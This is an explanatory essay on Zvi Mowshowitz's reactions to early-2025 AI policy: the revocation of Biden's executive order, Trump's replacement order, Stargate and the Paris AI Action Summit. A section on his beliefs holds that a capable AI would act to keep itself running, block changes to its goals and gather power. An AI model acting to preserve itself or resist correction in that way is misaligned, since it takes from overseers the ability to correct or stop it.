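# Zvi Mowshowitz on the Trump administration's first AI moves and the Paris AI Action Summit

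## Who is Zvi Mowshowitz, and where did AI policy stand in January 2025?

Zvi Mowshowitz is an American writer, based in New York, who covers artificial intelligence weekly in his free newsletter, *Don't Worry About the Vase*. He believes that AI more capable than people would by default kill everyone, and he judges governments largely by whether they are trying to prevent this. In early 2025, US policy on AI changed direction within weeks. President Trump took office, revoked President Biden's AI order and issued his own. OpenAI and its partners announced an enormous computing venture, and governments met in Paris for a summit where safety was a lower priority than before. Mowshowitz wrote about these events as they happened. To understand his reactions, readers need to know how he works, what he already believed, and what Biden and two earlier summits had put in place.

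### The newsletter

Mowshowitz publishes about five posts a week, including a long roundup of AI news. He has numbered the roundups since *AI #1* (2023), which he wrote after Microsoft's Bing chatbot, also known as Sydney, began insulting and threatening its users. By mid-January 2025 he had reached *AI #99* (2025), whose table of contents has 26 entries. Many section titles recur from week to week, including "The Quest for Sane Regulations", the regular policy section. The early sections cover practical uses of language models, and the later ones cover policy and the danger of extinction. Large events get their own posts. Biden's order got two in 2023, one on the text and one on other people's reactions. In the 2024 podcast episode *Zvi Mowshowitz on sleeping on sleeper agents*, 80,000 Hours reckoned that he had spent as much time tracking AI over the previous two years as anyone in the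 world.

Mowshowitz's roundups mix his own commentary with other people's words. Typically he quotes a post or an article after the speaker's name, then comments in his own voice without naming himself. In the policy section of *AI #99*, for instance, he quotes a *Wall Street Journal* article in which Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, and Matt Pottinger call for tighter rules on chip exports to keep America ahead of China. He agrees with all their concrete suggestions but is disappointed, because he had hoped Amodei would avoid that kind of rivalry talk. A reader who mistook the quotation for Mowshowitz's opinion would misunderstand his view of the race with China, even though they would get his view of export rules roughly right.

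Readers can also mistake his invented dialogue for real quotations. In the same issue, he mocks *New Scientist* for reporting a test of outdated chatbots, using an imaginary conversation between the magazine and its grandmother that is formatted exactly like his real quotations. The audio edition uses several voices to help listeners tell quoted people apart, according to *A Note from Your DWATV Audio Producer*.

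In his introduction to the newsletter, Mowshowitz says that he shortens and tidies quotations, usually without marking the change, and that he works too fast to check every fact. He advises readers to check the original when it matters. His posts are therefore good evidence of what he thought in a given week, but weaker evidence of what a document contains. He also tries to avoid heavily political subjects, which the change of administration made difficult.

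### What he believes about AI

Mowshowitz listed his premises in *AI #1*. He holds that artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with roughly the full range of human intellectual abilities, is physically possible and could arrive remarkably soon, though it might not. Such a machine could have any goal, since intelligence does not guarantee good values. Whatever its goal, a capable enough machine would have reason to keep itself running, stop people from changing its goal, and gather resources and power, because these help with almost any aim. He concludes that a sufficiently capable AGI kills everyone unless its makers prevent this. He thinks preventing it, a task known as alignment, is extremely hard and has to work the first time, because people could not stop a hostile system far smarter than themselves.

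He argues that competition makes all of this worse, because every developer has less time and any one of them can make the fatal mistake. He compares people who worry mainly about who builds AGI first to monkeys fighting over a poisoned banana.

The list is a statement of belief more than an argument. Mowshowitz writes that he lacks the space and the skill to justify it in full, and he refers readers to others, chiefly the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. The most important claim is probably the one about the first try. A reader who expects developers to correct alignment failures by trial and error, as engineers do with most technologies, has little reason to accept the rest, and much of Mowshowitz's anger at governments in 2025 depends on that claim.

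In 2023, Mowshowitz was more doubtful that AGI would come soon than most people he knew who shared his fears. His view had shifted by *AI #99*, which discusses an essay by Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum. Buterin asked what to do in an inconvenient world where the risk is high and the technology might be less than five years away. Mowshowitz replied that this was now the baseline scenario.

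He asks governments for modest measures compared with the danger he fears. In his reply to Buterin, he argues that opponents will attack any flexible rule as giving officials unlimited discretion, so the remaining option is to pass clean, simple rules, especially transparency requirements, and hope to do more later. In *The Paris AI Anti-Safety Summit* (2025), he calls for governments to start gathering information and building expertise immediately so that they can intervene if AGI turns out to be close. He rejects the common proposal to regulate AI use by use, arguing in *AI #100* (2025) that such rules would obstruct helpful products in medicine or hiring while leaving anyone free to build and release a system smarter than people.

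### Biden's order

Executive Order 14110, which Biden signed on 30 October 2023, came closest to what he wanted. An executive order is a written instruction from the president to federal agencies, and a later president can revoke it. EO 14110 ran to a little under 20,000 words, most of which told agencies to write reports and guidelines on subjects from labels for AI-made images to visas for AI researchers. Morrison Foerster's *The AI Executive Order* notes that the order also, unusually, placed duties directly on private companies.

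Those duties are in section 4.2 of the order, which the government printed in the Federal Register (2023). Companies developing the most powerful general-purpose models, or intending to, had to tell the government about:

- training under way or planned, and the measures protecting it from sophisticated attackers;
- who held the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its output, and how the company guarded them;
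- the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to draw out dangerous behaviour, and what the company had done in response.

Until officials published guidance on such tests, companies had to include any results on whether a model could make biological weapons easier to obtain, find and exploit software flaws, influence events or replicate itself. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report the clusters' locations and computing power.

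The order also contained a provisional definition of "powerful", which the Commerce Department could revise. It covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations (individual calculations), or more than 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences. The threshold for computing clusters was a theoretical capacity of 10^20 operations a second. A cluster of that size would need about twelve days at full capacity to perform 10^26 operations. Understanding AI's *Joe Biden's ambitious plan to regulate AI, explained* gives a rumoured figure of about a fifth of 10^26 operations for training GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, so the rule was aimed at the next generation of models.

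Biden relied for legal authority on the Defense Production Act, which the Mercatus Center, a research centre, describes as a Cold War-era law giving presidents powers to ensure the nation's defence. In *On the Executive Order* (2023), written after he had read the whole text, Mowshowitz pleaded with presidents to stop invoking that law. He also thought the order's definition of AI was terrible, and asked whether it would cover an automatic toilet flusher. But he called the compute threshold the biggest thing in the document, and stressed that it barred no activity, since a company could train whatever it liked provided it told the government.

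One reader replied under Mowshowitz's post that the 10^26 threshold was far too high, since informing the government is so little work for a company and some people expected a model of that size to be dangerous within a few years. Mowshowitz accepted there was a real risk that the threshold was too high, but thought a lower one would have met much more resistance. AI as Normal Technology's *What the executive order means for openness in AI* was more sceptical, saying that the usefulness of the reports depends partly on whether computing power is a good proxy for risk. That doubt grew once a Chinese company began producing strong models cheaply.

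### What Biden added on his way out

Biden took two more steps on AI in his last days in office. In *AI #99*, Mowshowitz called both merely "proposed" because Trump could undo or modify either.

One was an order to get at least three sites for frontier AI data centres, which can train the most capable models, running on federal land by the end of 2027. Mowshowitz did not believe the timetable. He called the order an "everything bagel", meaning a policy so loaded with side goals that the main one suffers, and listed community approval, benefits for workers, stable electricity prices and American-made chips among those side goals. He did identify one actual safety requirement, which was that the owners help the AI Safety Institute (the government body that tests frontier models) evaluate the models developed or run at those sites.

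The other step, the "diffusion rule", aimed to keep computing power from China by restricting who could buy advanced AI chips. Close American allies, a group that excluded several NATO members, could buy almost without limit. Most countries fell into a second tier, and each could buy up to about 50,000 graphics processors, the chips used for training AI, in total from 2025 to 2027. A company could get a much higher limit of its own by meeting American standards on security and human rights. The rule also covered exports of the weights of closed frontier models, again with a threshold of 10^26 operations.

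Mowshowitz had read every word of Biden's 2023 order, but he refused to read this rule. He relied on news reports, the political scientist Henry Farrell and the chip analysts at SemiAnalysis. Farrell presented the rule as five bets: that more computing power would keep producing better AI, that AGI was near, that the controls would work, that the government had the capacity to run them, and that Trump's administration would go along. Mowshowitz thought the case for the rule required fewer assumptions. He argued that an advantage in chips would matter in almost any future, if only for running more copies of better models. He also thought Farrell had left out the danger that the rule might push some countries towards China or hurt allies for nothing.

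He was unsure how much the rule would accomplish, and he wanted it limited to security. He agreed with SemiAnalysis that Trump would probably keep it, and he expected Trump to enjoy trading exemptions for other things.

In mid-January 2025, the US government had a way to learn what companies were training and a plan to control where the hardware went. Trump could drop both because Congress hadn't passed them into law.

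### Bletchley and Seoul

Abroad, the main achievement was a series of summits. Britain held the first at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and China took part. In his retrospective account in *The Paris AI Anti-Safety Summit*, Mowshowitz thinks little of the Bletchley Declaration's prose but values its core, in which governments acknowledged risks and committed to developing policies to address them. They also agreed to keep meeting.

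The summits obtained promises from companies. The practical work at Bletchley concerned what the industry then called responsible scaling policies. At Seoul, in May 2024, leading developers committed to publishing safety frameworks, documents that set out which dangerous capabilities a company tests for and what it will do if it finds them. By the time of the Paris summit, every major Western developer had issued one, by Mowshowitz's count. The quality was uneven. He compared Meta's to a child whose mother is making him apologise, but was pleasantly surprised by Microsoft's, which uses the same figure of 10^26 operations as one trigger for testing.

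No law enforces these promises. Mowshowitz thinks they can work, but only if all four of these conditions hold: only a few companies matter, the companies are willing, outsiders can see what they are doing, and governments would step in before things got out of hand. EO 14110 was relevant to the third condition, outside visibility, so he saw the American reporting rule and the international promises as parts of one system.

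The summits also produced the International AI Safety Report, an expert survey of the evidence on AI risks. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI governance researcher whom Mowshowitz often quotes, compared it to the UN climate panel's reports.

### From 20 January to 11 February 2025

DeepSeek's r1, a Chinese model, affected how people reacted to everything that followed. It is a reasoning model, which works through a problem in writing before it answers, and anyone could use it for free. DeepSeek had already impressed people with an earlier model, v3, which it reportedly trained for about $5.5 million. Mowshowitz accepted that figure for the computing alone but noted that it left out the cost of the team, and he could not rule out that DeepSeek had used more chips than it admitted. In *AI #100* he says he now turns to r1 first for a large share of his questions. Many politicians took r1 as proof that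 China had caught up and that America had to stop being cautious. Mowshowitz thought they were panicking, since DeepSeek had not fully caught up and was short of good chips.

- **20 January:** Trump took office and revoked EO 14110.
- **20 January:** DeepSeek released r1.
- **21 January:** OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate, a private venture that intended to invest $500 billion in computing for OpenAI.
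- **23 January:** Trump signed EO 14179, "Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence", which called for a new AI Action Plan.
- **10 February:** The AI Action Summit opened in Paris.
- **11 February:** Vice President JD Vance told the summit that he had come to talk about AI opportunity rather than AI safety, and the United States and Britain declined to sign its closing statement.

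## What did he make of the revoked order, the new order and Stargate?

### The revocation

Trump had promised during his campaign to repeal Biden's AI order. He did so within hours of his inauguration, when he cancelled nearly 80 Biden-era actions together, according to Route Fifty's *Trump axes Biden's AI executive order* (2025).

Mowshowitz gave the news a single paragraph in *AI #100*. He began by noting that revoking an order does not automatically undo the rules agencies have already put into effect under it. He thought the compute threshold for reporting to the government mattered most. Unfortunately, he wrote, several people had claimed that this part would lapse, because agencies had somehow carried out everything in the order except this. If they were right, he wrote, the country would need state action even more, and he would consider the case for leaving AI to the federal government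 tested and found wrong.

He was right about the law. Kumayama, Levi and Ridgway, three lawyers at Skadden, also concluded in *Broad Biden Order Is Withdrawn* (2025) that what agencies had put in place did not automatically disappear, and that many of Biden's directives, such as those on promoting competition and American leadership, seemed consistent with Trump's own goals. The AI Safety Institute survived too. David Robusto, an analyst at the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, points out in *Trump's Week One Actions on AI, What's Affected, and What Comes Next?* (2025) that the Commerce Department had created it under older powers. Robusto expected the institute to face intense scrutiny and at the very least a new name.

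The claims about the reporting requirement were also correct. The Commerce Department had proposed a rule in the Federal Register (2024) that September requiring companies above the threshold to report every quarter on what they had done and what they planned for the next six months. A company that dropped below the threshold would have had to keep filing until it had sent seven reports in a row with nothing new. But the department never finalized the rule, and Trump's general freeze on unfinished regulations stopped it. Robusto thought it was unlikely to survive in that form because some Republicans in Congress objected to Biden's use of the Defense Production Act to collect the information.

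The people Mowshowitz had heard from were less accurate about the rest of the order. A second reporting rule, which would have made American cloud companies identify foreign customers training large models on their machines, was stuck at the same stage. The government had already collected some information about frontier models through a mandatory survey, which the Commerce Department sent in January 2024 to the companies it believed were building or planning them. Officials therefore had one set of answers, by then about a year old, and no system for updating it. They could still demand new answers under the Defense Production Act, but revoking Biden's order had removed the instruction to use that power.

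The administration moved some way back towards testing in June 2026, when Trump signed an order setting up voluntary testing of advanced models before release. According to Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026), some people had pushed to make it compulsory, but David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, secured the voluntary version and a short testing window of 30 days. The order also states that nothing in the relevant section authorises compulsory licences or permits for new models, neither of which Biden's reporting rule had required.

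The last step of Mowshowitz's argument, about the states, is the most open to dispute, because it can convince only someone who already thinks the reports were worth having. The administration could reply that the federal government had handled the matter by deciding against them. Still, there was little sign of a federal alternative. Bloomberg Government's *Biden's Sweeping AI Order Scrapped by Trump in Regulatory Reset* noted that Congress had struggled to pass AI legislation and that some states were developing their own frameworks.

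Mowshowitz returned to the consequences of inaction two weeks later, in *AI #102* (2025). Senator Josh Hawley had introduced a bill to ban both exporting AI to China and importing it from there, and Mowshowitz thought downloading DeepSeek's r1 could plausibly carry a penalty of 20 years in prison under it. He opposed the bill, partly because it had no threshold of any kind, whether for computing power, capability or cost. He blamed Hawley's proposal on the vacuum left by the failure of SB 1047, a Californian bill on frontier models that he had supported.

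### The case for scrapping Biden's order

The White House gave its reasons in a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Takes Action to Enhance America's AI Leadership* (2025), which called Biden's requirements "unnecessarily burdensome" and argued that they would stifle private innovation and threaten America's technological lead. Outside supporters made similar arguments. The Washington Times (2025) quoted Bob Gourley, a former technology chief at the Defense Intelligence Agency, who attributed Biden's order to "AI doomers" and argued that most of AI's problems require faster innovation. The education company DeepLearning.AI argued in *White House Orders Muscular AI Policy* that Biden had been guarding against hypothetical risks rather than actual ones.

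The complaint about the burden of the reporting requirement is weak, because in practice companies faced one survey and a proposal for quarterly forms that never took effect. In the Federal Register's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (December 2025), Trump still described the order as an attempt to "paralyze this industry". Critics had better grounds for objecting to the use of the Defense Production Act, and Mowshowitz agreed with them on that.

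The argument about hypothetical risks is more serious, because if dangerous capabilities are decades away, reports about them are a burden and protect nobody. But a government that doesn't collect this information will find it hard to tell when the risks have become real. Mowshowitz thought that might be only a few years off, so he cared more about the threshold than about anything else in the order.

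### What he welcomed

Mowshowitz liked some of what Trump did that week. In *AI #100* he called the new energy policy bold, including what he described as widespread exemptions from the National Environmental Policy Act, which makes federal agencies study a project's environmental effects before approving it. He also endorsed the company Scale AI's appeal to build more energy, though he was appalled that its newspaper advertisement presented AI as a war to win. Rebecca Grant reported with approval in *Trump Cleans Up AI Policy to Beat China* that Trump had promised to use emergency declarations to speed up power plants next to data centres.

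Both measures Biden added in his last days survived Trump's first week. Trump left the order on data centres on federal land in place until July 2025, according to Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. Chapter 119*. The diffusion rule on chip exports also stayed, and Mowshowitz largely agreed with the policy writer Dean Ball that if the government was going to restrict chips, it might as well do so in a way that could work. In May 2025 the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the rule. A year later the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, decided that this announcement counted as a rule under the law that lets Congress review regulations. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) concluded that the diffusion rule remained legally in effect.

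Mowshowitz discussed a claim that Trump's staff had written many of the first executive orders with ChatGPT. His evidence was thin, mainly a pseudonymous poster's assertion and a journalist's complaint about careless drafting. He did not object to staff using ChatGPT if they did a decent job, and he guessed that the orders would have been worse without it.

### The replacement order

EO 14179, which Trump signed on 23 January, takes up less than two pages in the Federal Register's *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Its policy is a single sentence, which commits the country to keeping and extending its "global AI dominance" for the sake of human flourishing, a competitive economy and national security. The order has three main instructions:

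- Trump's advisers on science, on AI and crypto, and on national security had 180 days to submit an action plan for achieving that policy.
- The same advisers had to review immediately everything that agencies had done under EO 14110 and identify anything that might obstruct the policy. Agencies then had to suspend, revise or rescind those measures where the law allowed, and to grant whatever exemptions they could in the meantime.
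- The White House budget office had 60 days to revise two memoranda on how the government uses and buys AI.

The order also calls for AI systems "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas". It uses the word "safe" only once, when it cites the title of Biden's order, EO 14110. Trump had already revoked that order three days earlier, and the new one, EO 14179, refers to it as "revoked", although the White House fact sheet attributes the revocation to EO 14179.

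Mowshowitz wrote only a few paragraphs about the new order, in *AI #101* (2025). By then DeepSeek dominated the news, and he said the signing seemed like ages ago. He quoted the forecaster Peter Wildeford's summary, "The plan is to make a plan." He acknowledged that the talk of dominance and competitiveness could mean moving as fast as possible with no room for safety, which he thought was no way to preserve national security.

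But he found one hopeful sign in the phrase "human flourishing". He called it a shibboleth among people worried about AI, who use it to mean a future that still has value for humans. That future requires people to stay alive and probably in control, so a government that meant the phrase seriously would have to care about alignment. He left open whether this government meant it, and added that the week's events had not improved the outlook.

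This was a generous reading of two words. The fact sheet also promises an approach "rooted in free speech and human flourishing", which sounds more like ordinary political language than a coded reference to extinction. Trump gave slightly better evidence on 25 January, when a reporter asked him about artificial superintelligence. He replied that there are always risks, and compared the danger to a rabbit that gets away, which "we're not going to let" happen. Mowshowitz called this excellent news, assuming he had understood it. He also thought that Trump was, for now, in thrall to people whose only priority was beating China.

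He was charitable again in *AI #102*, and this time he was probably wrong. He quoted a *Washington Post* article about Trump's allies drafting an AI order that would review "unnecessary and burdensome regulations", and presumed that this meant things like building permits, which he thought would be fine. The article was old enough to call Trump a former president and his second administration a possibility, but Mowshowitz discussed the order as though it were still to come. By then the White House had published the fact sheet, which uses almost the same words about Biden's requirements for AI developers.

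### Stargate and its money

Mowshowitz covered Stargate in a long post, *Stargate AI-1* (2025). The founders described it as a new company that "intends to invest $500 billion over the next four years" in computing infrastructure for OpenAI in the United States, starting with $100 billion immediately. The first investors were OpenAI, the Japanese group SoftBank, the software company Oracle and the investment fund MGX. SoftBank was responsible for finance and OpenAI for operations, and SoftBank's head, Masayoshi Son, became chairman. Work had already begun at a site in Texas.

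Mowshowitz went through the announcement line by line and pointed out that "intends" does not mean a company has the money or will definitely spend it. Elon Musk, then a Trump ally and a rival of OpenAI, posted that the partners did not have the money and that SoftBank had secured well under $10 billion. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told Musk he was wrong and invited him to visit the Texas site. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, was asked about it on television and said only that he could cover his own $80 billion.

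Mowshowitz had no doubt that the companies could find the money if one counted Stargate's technology partners Microsoft and Nvidia, the chipmaker. But SoftBank was responsible for the funding, and a building site in Texas was not evidence that SoftBank had the money. He concluded that the partners intended to *raise* $500 billion, and that the announcement would help them do it. In *AI #102* he put the amount secured at $52 billion, about half of the first $100 billion and a tenth of the total. He didn't think Altman had needed to deceive Trump about this, because Trump had been a property developer and would be used to people claiming to have money in order to get it.

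He was also unsure that $500 billion was remarkable. Microsoft was investing $80 billion a year in data centres, or $400 billion over five years, and he expected the actual total to exceed $500 billion. The comparison is a little unfair, because Stargate's money was for four years, in which Microsoft would invest $320 billion at its current rate. Mowshowitz acknowledged that Microsoft was also building for all its customers, while Stargate was for OpenAI alone. He still thought that investment on this scale was already under way and that Stargate, if it happened, would not be a major change.

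Mowshowitz was puzzled that anyone would spend $500 billion on computers for OpenAI when investors had recently valued it at around $170 billion. One possible explanation was that the profits would go to whoever owned the computers, but he found that odd, since a successful OpenAI should benefit greatly from economies of scale. He explained the gap by saying that the $170 billion covered only the part of OpenAI that outsiders could invest in, and that the non-profit that controlled the company still owned most of the potential gains. He therefore thought that OpenAI's plan to become a for-profit company could turn out to be one of the largest thefts in history.

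His own reading of "intends" suggests a simpler explanation. Investors may not have priced in a $500 billion project because they did not expect all of it to happen. A company can also rent equipment worth more than the company itself if someone else will take the risk of owning it.

### Jobs, and Trump's part in it

The founders promised hundreds of thousands of American jobs, and Trump promised 100,000 "almost immediately". Mowshowitz found this absurd from people who were trying to build machines that could do anything a human mind can do. He quoted the economist Samuel Hammond, who imagined a pitch for digital brains better than human ones that would also, by the way, create over 100,000 well-paid jobs. The project can still create jobs for a while, because people have to build the data centres before the machines in them can replace workers. But Mowshowitz objected that the politicians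 were talking about the smaller and shorter-lived effect. He preferred Trump's emphasis on curing diseases, which he considered a real benefit.

Mowshowitz thought Trump deserved some credit for Stargate. Many of the people he quoted gave Trump none, because the money was private, construction had started before he took office, and he had a history of announcing projects that were already in progress. Mowshowitz argued that building AI infrastructure in America takes demand, money and permission, and that permission had been missing. The investors could now expect exemptions from environmental review and fewer side requirements of the kind he had criticised in Biden's data-centre order.

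He also believed Son's story about how the number grew, though he knew Son had every reason to flatter a new president. Son said he had promised Trump $100 billion in December, Trump had told him to go for $200 billion, and he had come back with $500 billion. Mowshowitz called this "Grade-A handling" of a man who likes to think big. The argument about permits is the stronger of the two, but it applies mainly to later sites, because the partners had started building in Texas without Trump's help.

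Some Trump supporters turned against Stargate because they heard that AI might design mRNA vaccines. Mowshowitz hoped that people worried about extinction from AI would care whether such arguments were true, and not use them just because they were convenient.

### Why he came close to despair

Mowshowitz doubted that the money for Stargate existed and thought that much of the spending would have happened anyway. He still ended the post by saying that it was easy to see how someone could despair of human survival. His reasons were Stargate's size, the pressure that DeepSeek's models put on everyone to go faster, and the nationalist language coming from all sides, including Anthropic, which he had hoped would be more careful. Together these suggested to him that companies would build machines smarter than people as quickly as they could and put them in charge of everything, with almost no margin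 for error. On his premises, this kills everyone by default. He thought it could do so even if the technical problems of alignment proved quite solvable, because nobody in a race that close would take the time to solve them.

He saw little sign that anyone involved would slow down. OpenAI had promised in 2023 to devote 20% of its computing power to safety research, and *Fortune* later reported that it had not done so. When people asked whether Stargate would honour the promise, an OpenAI employee who posts as Roon replied that he would do his part. "So that's a no, then," Mowshowitz wrote. Reporters hardly seemed interested either, asking a single question about the project in half an hour, according to one observer he quoted.

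He still hoped that technical solutions existed, and he advised readers to think like gamers, who often play their best when their position is desperate. But he wrote that "weeks like this do not make it easy to keep up hope."

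## Why did he call the Paris meeting an anti-safety summit?

Mowshowitz meant the title *The Paris AI Anti-Safety Summit* literally. He argued that governments had started these summits to coordinate on AI safety and had used this one to coordinate against it. His evidence was the closing statement, Vance's speech and the behaviour of the French hosts. The statement shows neglect of safety more than hostility to it, so his case depends mostly on the speech and the hosts' behaviour.

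### The statement

The short statement, as published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025), lists six priorities, including wider access to AI, innovation without market concentration, good effects on jobs, and sustainability. The signatories announced modest practical steps: a platform and incubator for "public interest" AI, an observatory to study AI's energy use, and a network of observatories to study its effects on jobs.

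Mowshowitz called this "actively worse than nothing". He complained that the drafters cared about linguistic diversity and had not written a word about safeguards, transparency, safety frameworks, catastrophic risks or even previous commitments. He was wrong about transparency and previous commitments. The signatories praise the Bletchley and Seoul summits for advancing cooperation on AI safety, note the voluntary commitments that companies made there, and promise to continue work on transparency. Mowshowitz was reacting to a leaked draft, but that draft, dated 30 January and printed in Transformer's *Leaked*, contains the same sentences.

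He was right about the omission he minded most. The only specific risks the signatories promise to keep addressing are those to "information integrity", such as disinformation. They don't mention biological weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control. At Seoul, governments had agreed to define thresholds at which a model's risks would be severe without safeguards, and they hoped to have proposals ready before Paris. As Transformer pointed out, the Paris draft had no such thresholds and no plan for developing them. The governments' statement didn't mention that they had missed their own target.

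### Why Britain and the United States refused to sign

The 60 signatories on Canada's list are the European Union, the African Union Commission and 58 states, including China and India. Wildeford's *Ten Takes on the Paris AI Action Summit* lists four countries besides Britain and the United States that signed at Bletchley but not in Paris: Israel, Saudi Arabia, Turkey and the Philippines.

A Downing Street spokesman said the declaration lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not sufficiently address harder questions about national security. Mowshowitz thought this was the right reason to refuse, though he would have put it more strongly. He may have given Britain too much credit. The same spokesman said the government agreed with much of the declaration, according to Storyfa's *UK and US snub France by refusing to sign AI summit declaration*, a copy of a report in *The Times*.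 Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI policy, told the paper he found it hard to identify what the government disagreed with in the text. According to Unique Tokens' *US and UK refuse to sign summit declaration on AI*, a repost of a *Financial Times* report, a person close to the government called the wording "too restrictive", which seems inconsistent with the objection that the text lacked substance.

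Many people suspected that Britain was simply following Washington. Downing Street denied this and told the BBC that it had acted in the national interest (*UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*). It also said it was not aware of the American reasons (City AM, *UK and US refuse to sign AI summit agreement*), although the American objections were already public.

Mowshowitz's account of the American refusal is much harsher. He wrote that the US delegation had demanded the omissions that made the statement so bad, and then still refused to sign because of its "DEI-flavored talk" (DEI stands for diversity, equity and inclusion). He based this on posts by people following the summit, chiefly Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who wrote that the US had barred the statement from mentioning existential risk, AI's environmental impact or the United Nations. In RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris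 AI Summit?*, Ó hÉigeartaigh gave his source as a report in *The Times* on the first day of the summit. Torchio (2025) repeats the claim in *The Paris Summit* without giving a source.

The statement itself casts doubt on this account. It mentions the United Nations and has a passage on AI, energy and the environment, so if American officials demanded those omissions, France did not agree to them. Existential risk is missing, but it was already missing from the leaked draft of 30 January, ten days after Trump took office, and the final version is almost word for word the same. The Council of the European Union's *End of written procedure* (2025) records that EU governments had unanimously endorsed the statement by 6 February. American officials could have had the subject of existential risk removed during Trump's first ten days, but the French needed little persuading, since Anne Bouverot,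 who ran the summit for Macron, had dismissed catastrophic risks as "science fiction".

The reports also disagree about why the Americans would not sign. *The Times* pointed to the words "inclusive" and "sustainable", which American officials had tried to remove. An official at the talks told the *Financial Times* that the language on multilateral cooperation had put the Americans off. Either way, the simplest explanation is that the Americans asked for changes, mostly didn't get them, and refused to sign. In Mowshowitz's version, they got what they wanted and walked out anyway. If the simpler explanation is right, France bears more of the blame for the silence about extinction.

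### Vance's case for building

According to the transcript in Roll Call's *Remarks* (2025), Vance argued that AI could bring an industrial revolution on the scale of the steam engine, but that this would never happen if overregulation deterred people from taking risks. As evidence, he said that small firms face endless legal costs under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, and that some have blocked European users to avoid complying. The Free Press praised the speech and noted that Europe leads in regulating AI but "lacks an actual AI industry".

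He also argued that big companies can survive rules that would put a start-up out of business, so politicians should ask who will benefit when a "massive incumbent" asks for safety regulation. He said workers have little to fear, because the most immediate uses of AI in law, medicine and manufacturing almost all help people do their jobs, and he expected higher productivity to raise wages.

Mowshowitz accepts the first argument for nearly every other technology. To explain why AI is different, he quoted Rob Miles, who makes videos about AI safety. Miles argued that most technologies fail in ways people survive, so governments should speed those up and leave superintelligence until someone has an idea how to control it. Mowshowitz also doubted that the administration really believed in building. He pointed to its tariffs on steel and aluminium, its threat of tariffs on chips, and its ban on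 wind and solar power on federal land. He wrote that an administration that was building everything would at least make sense to him.

This reply depends on his belief that people get only one try at superintelligence. Another reply, which doesn't need that premise, is that the GDPR applies to small businesses as well as large ones, whereas Biden's reporting rule would have covered only companies working at an enormous scale.

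### Did the big companies want regulation?

Mowshowitz called Vance's remarks about incumbents "lying". He said OpenAI, Microsoft, Google, Meta and Amazon had all vehemently opposed every relevant regulation, in public and in private. Wildeford also thought Vance was wrong about this, and wrote that big technology companies generally lobby against regulation.

The best test is SB 1047, the California bill that would have made developers of the largest models write and follow safety plans. OpenAI opposed it in an August 2024 letter to its sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener, arguing that the federal government should handle this. Google and Meta also wrote to Wiener to object. Anthropic asked for amendments, got many of them, and then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks, though it wasn't certain. Elon Musk posted that California should probably pass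 the bill, but Newsom vetoed it.

These positions fit Mowshowitz's description well, including his remark that support from Anthropic and Musk was lukewarm at best. But Vance had some basis for saying that AI companies ask for regulation. In May 2023, Sam Altman told a Senate hearing that the government should license the most powerful models. OpenAI had asked for regulation in general and then opposed an actual bill, so someone who remembered only the hearing could sincerely believe Vance's claim. Mowshowitz offers only his own word for what the companies say in private.

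Vance's point about incumbents could still hold for some rules, because a regulation can protect large companies even if they lobbied against it. But it is a weak objection to a rule that applies almost entirely to large companies.

### Jobs, and what Mowshowitz left out

Mowshowitz and Vance disagree less about jobs than the post's tone suggests. Mowshowitz agreed that AI would make people more productive, and thought it was probably creating more jobs than it destroyed at the time. He objected to the word "never" in Vance's claim that AI "will never replace human beings". He wrote that translators were already losing work and that Vance was stating an article of faith. Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had left OpenAI, was more polite. He said in *Emergency blog post* that nobody had a plan for ensuring the outcome Vance promised.

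Mowshowitz also overstated Vance's position when he claimed that Vance opposed taking "any precautions whatsoever of any kind". Near the end of the speech, Vance said he did not mean "that all concerns about safety go out the window". Mowshowitz does not quote this line, which appears in RedState's *Lightning in a Bottle* (2025). Vance also promised to protect American AI and chips from theft and misuse. Brundage guessed that Vance might accept light rules aimed at the most extreme risks, and thought Vance's aside about safety was in some ways stronger than anything in the leaked statement.

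Brundage admitted that he was reading between the lines. Vance attached no policy to the aside and immediately said that "focus matters" and that it should be on opportunity. Mowshowitz exaggerated, but he was right about the speech's direction.

### Macron, money and Mistral

Mowshowitz sums up what France cared about as "Money, dear boy." The evidence for this is good. Macron announced €109 billion of investment in French AI and advertised France's nuclear power stations with the slogan "plug, baby, plug". Wildeford also thought fundraising was the summit's main result. CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit* reports that Macron invited more than 1,000 participants, compared with about 100 at Bletchley, which helped attract investors but made agreement harder.

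Mowshowitz's second charge was that Mistral, France's best-known AI company, had captured the government. Mistral's co-founder Cédric O had been Macron's digital minister, and Transformer's *The embarrassing failure of the Paris AI Summit* also describes endless promotion of the company. This shows that Mistral had access, but not that it decided French policy, since Macron had his own reasons to promote a national champion. RUSI's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter* credits him with a broader aim, a "third way" in AI governance beyond American or Chinese leadership.

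More damagingly for Mistral, Wildeford reported that the company had promised at Seoul to publish a safety framework and still had not done so, and that hardly anyone seemed to care. The French government ran the summit, and Mistral was the obvious company for it to press. Mowshowitz still wrote that all the major Western labs had published frameworks, because he no longer considered Mistral a serious competitor.

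Wildeford was much happier about the money. He thought France could be a useful rival to American companies, and he preferred data centres in France to ones in China or the United Arab Emirates. Mowshowitz conceded only that France's nuclear plants made it a sensible place for some of the hardware.

### What was left of the summits

Mowshowitz expected the safety frameworks to be the summits' concrete legacy. Companies published several new ones around the time of the Paris meeting, and he graded them:

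- **Amazon:** strong on security, but otherwise a stripped-down version of Google's, and confused about catastrophic risks.
- **Microsoft:** a good definition of dangerous autonomy (a model that can do several days' worth of varied human work by itself), though nothing would stop managers who wanted to get around it.
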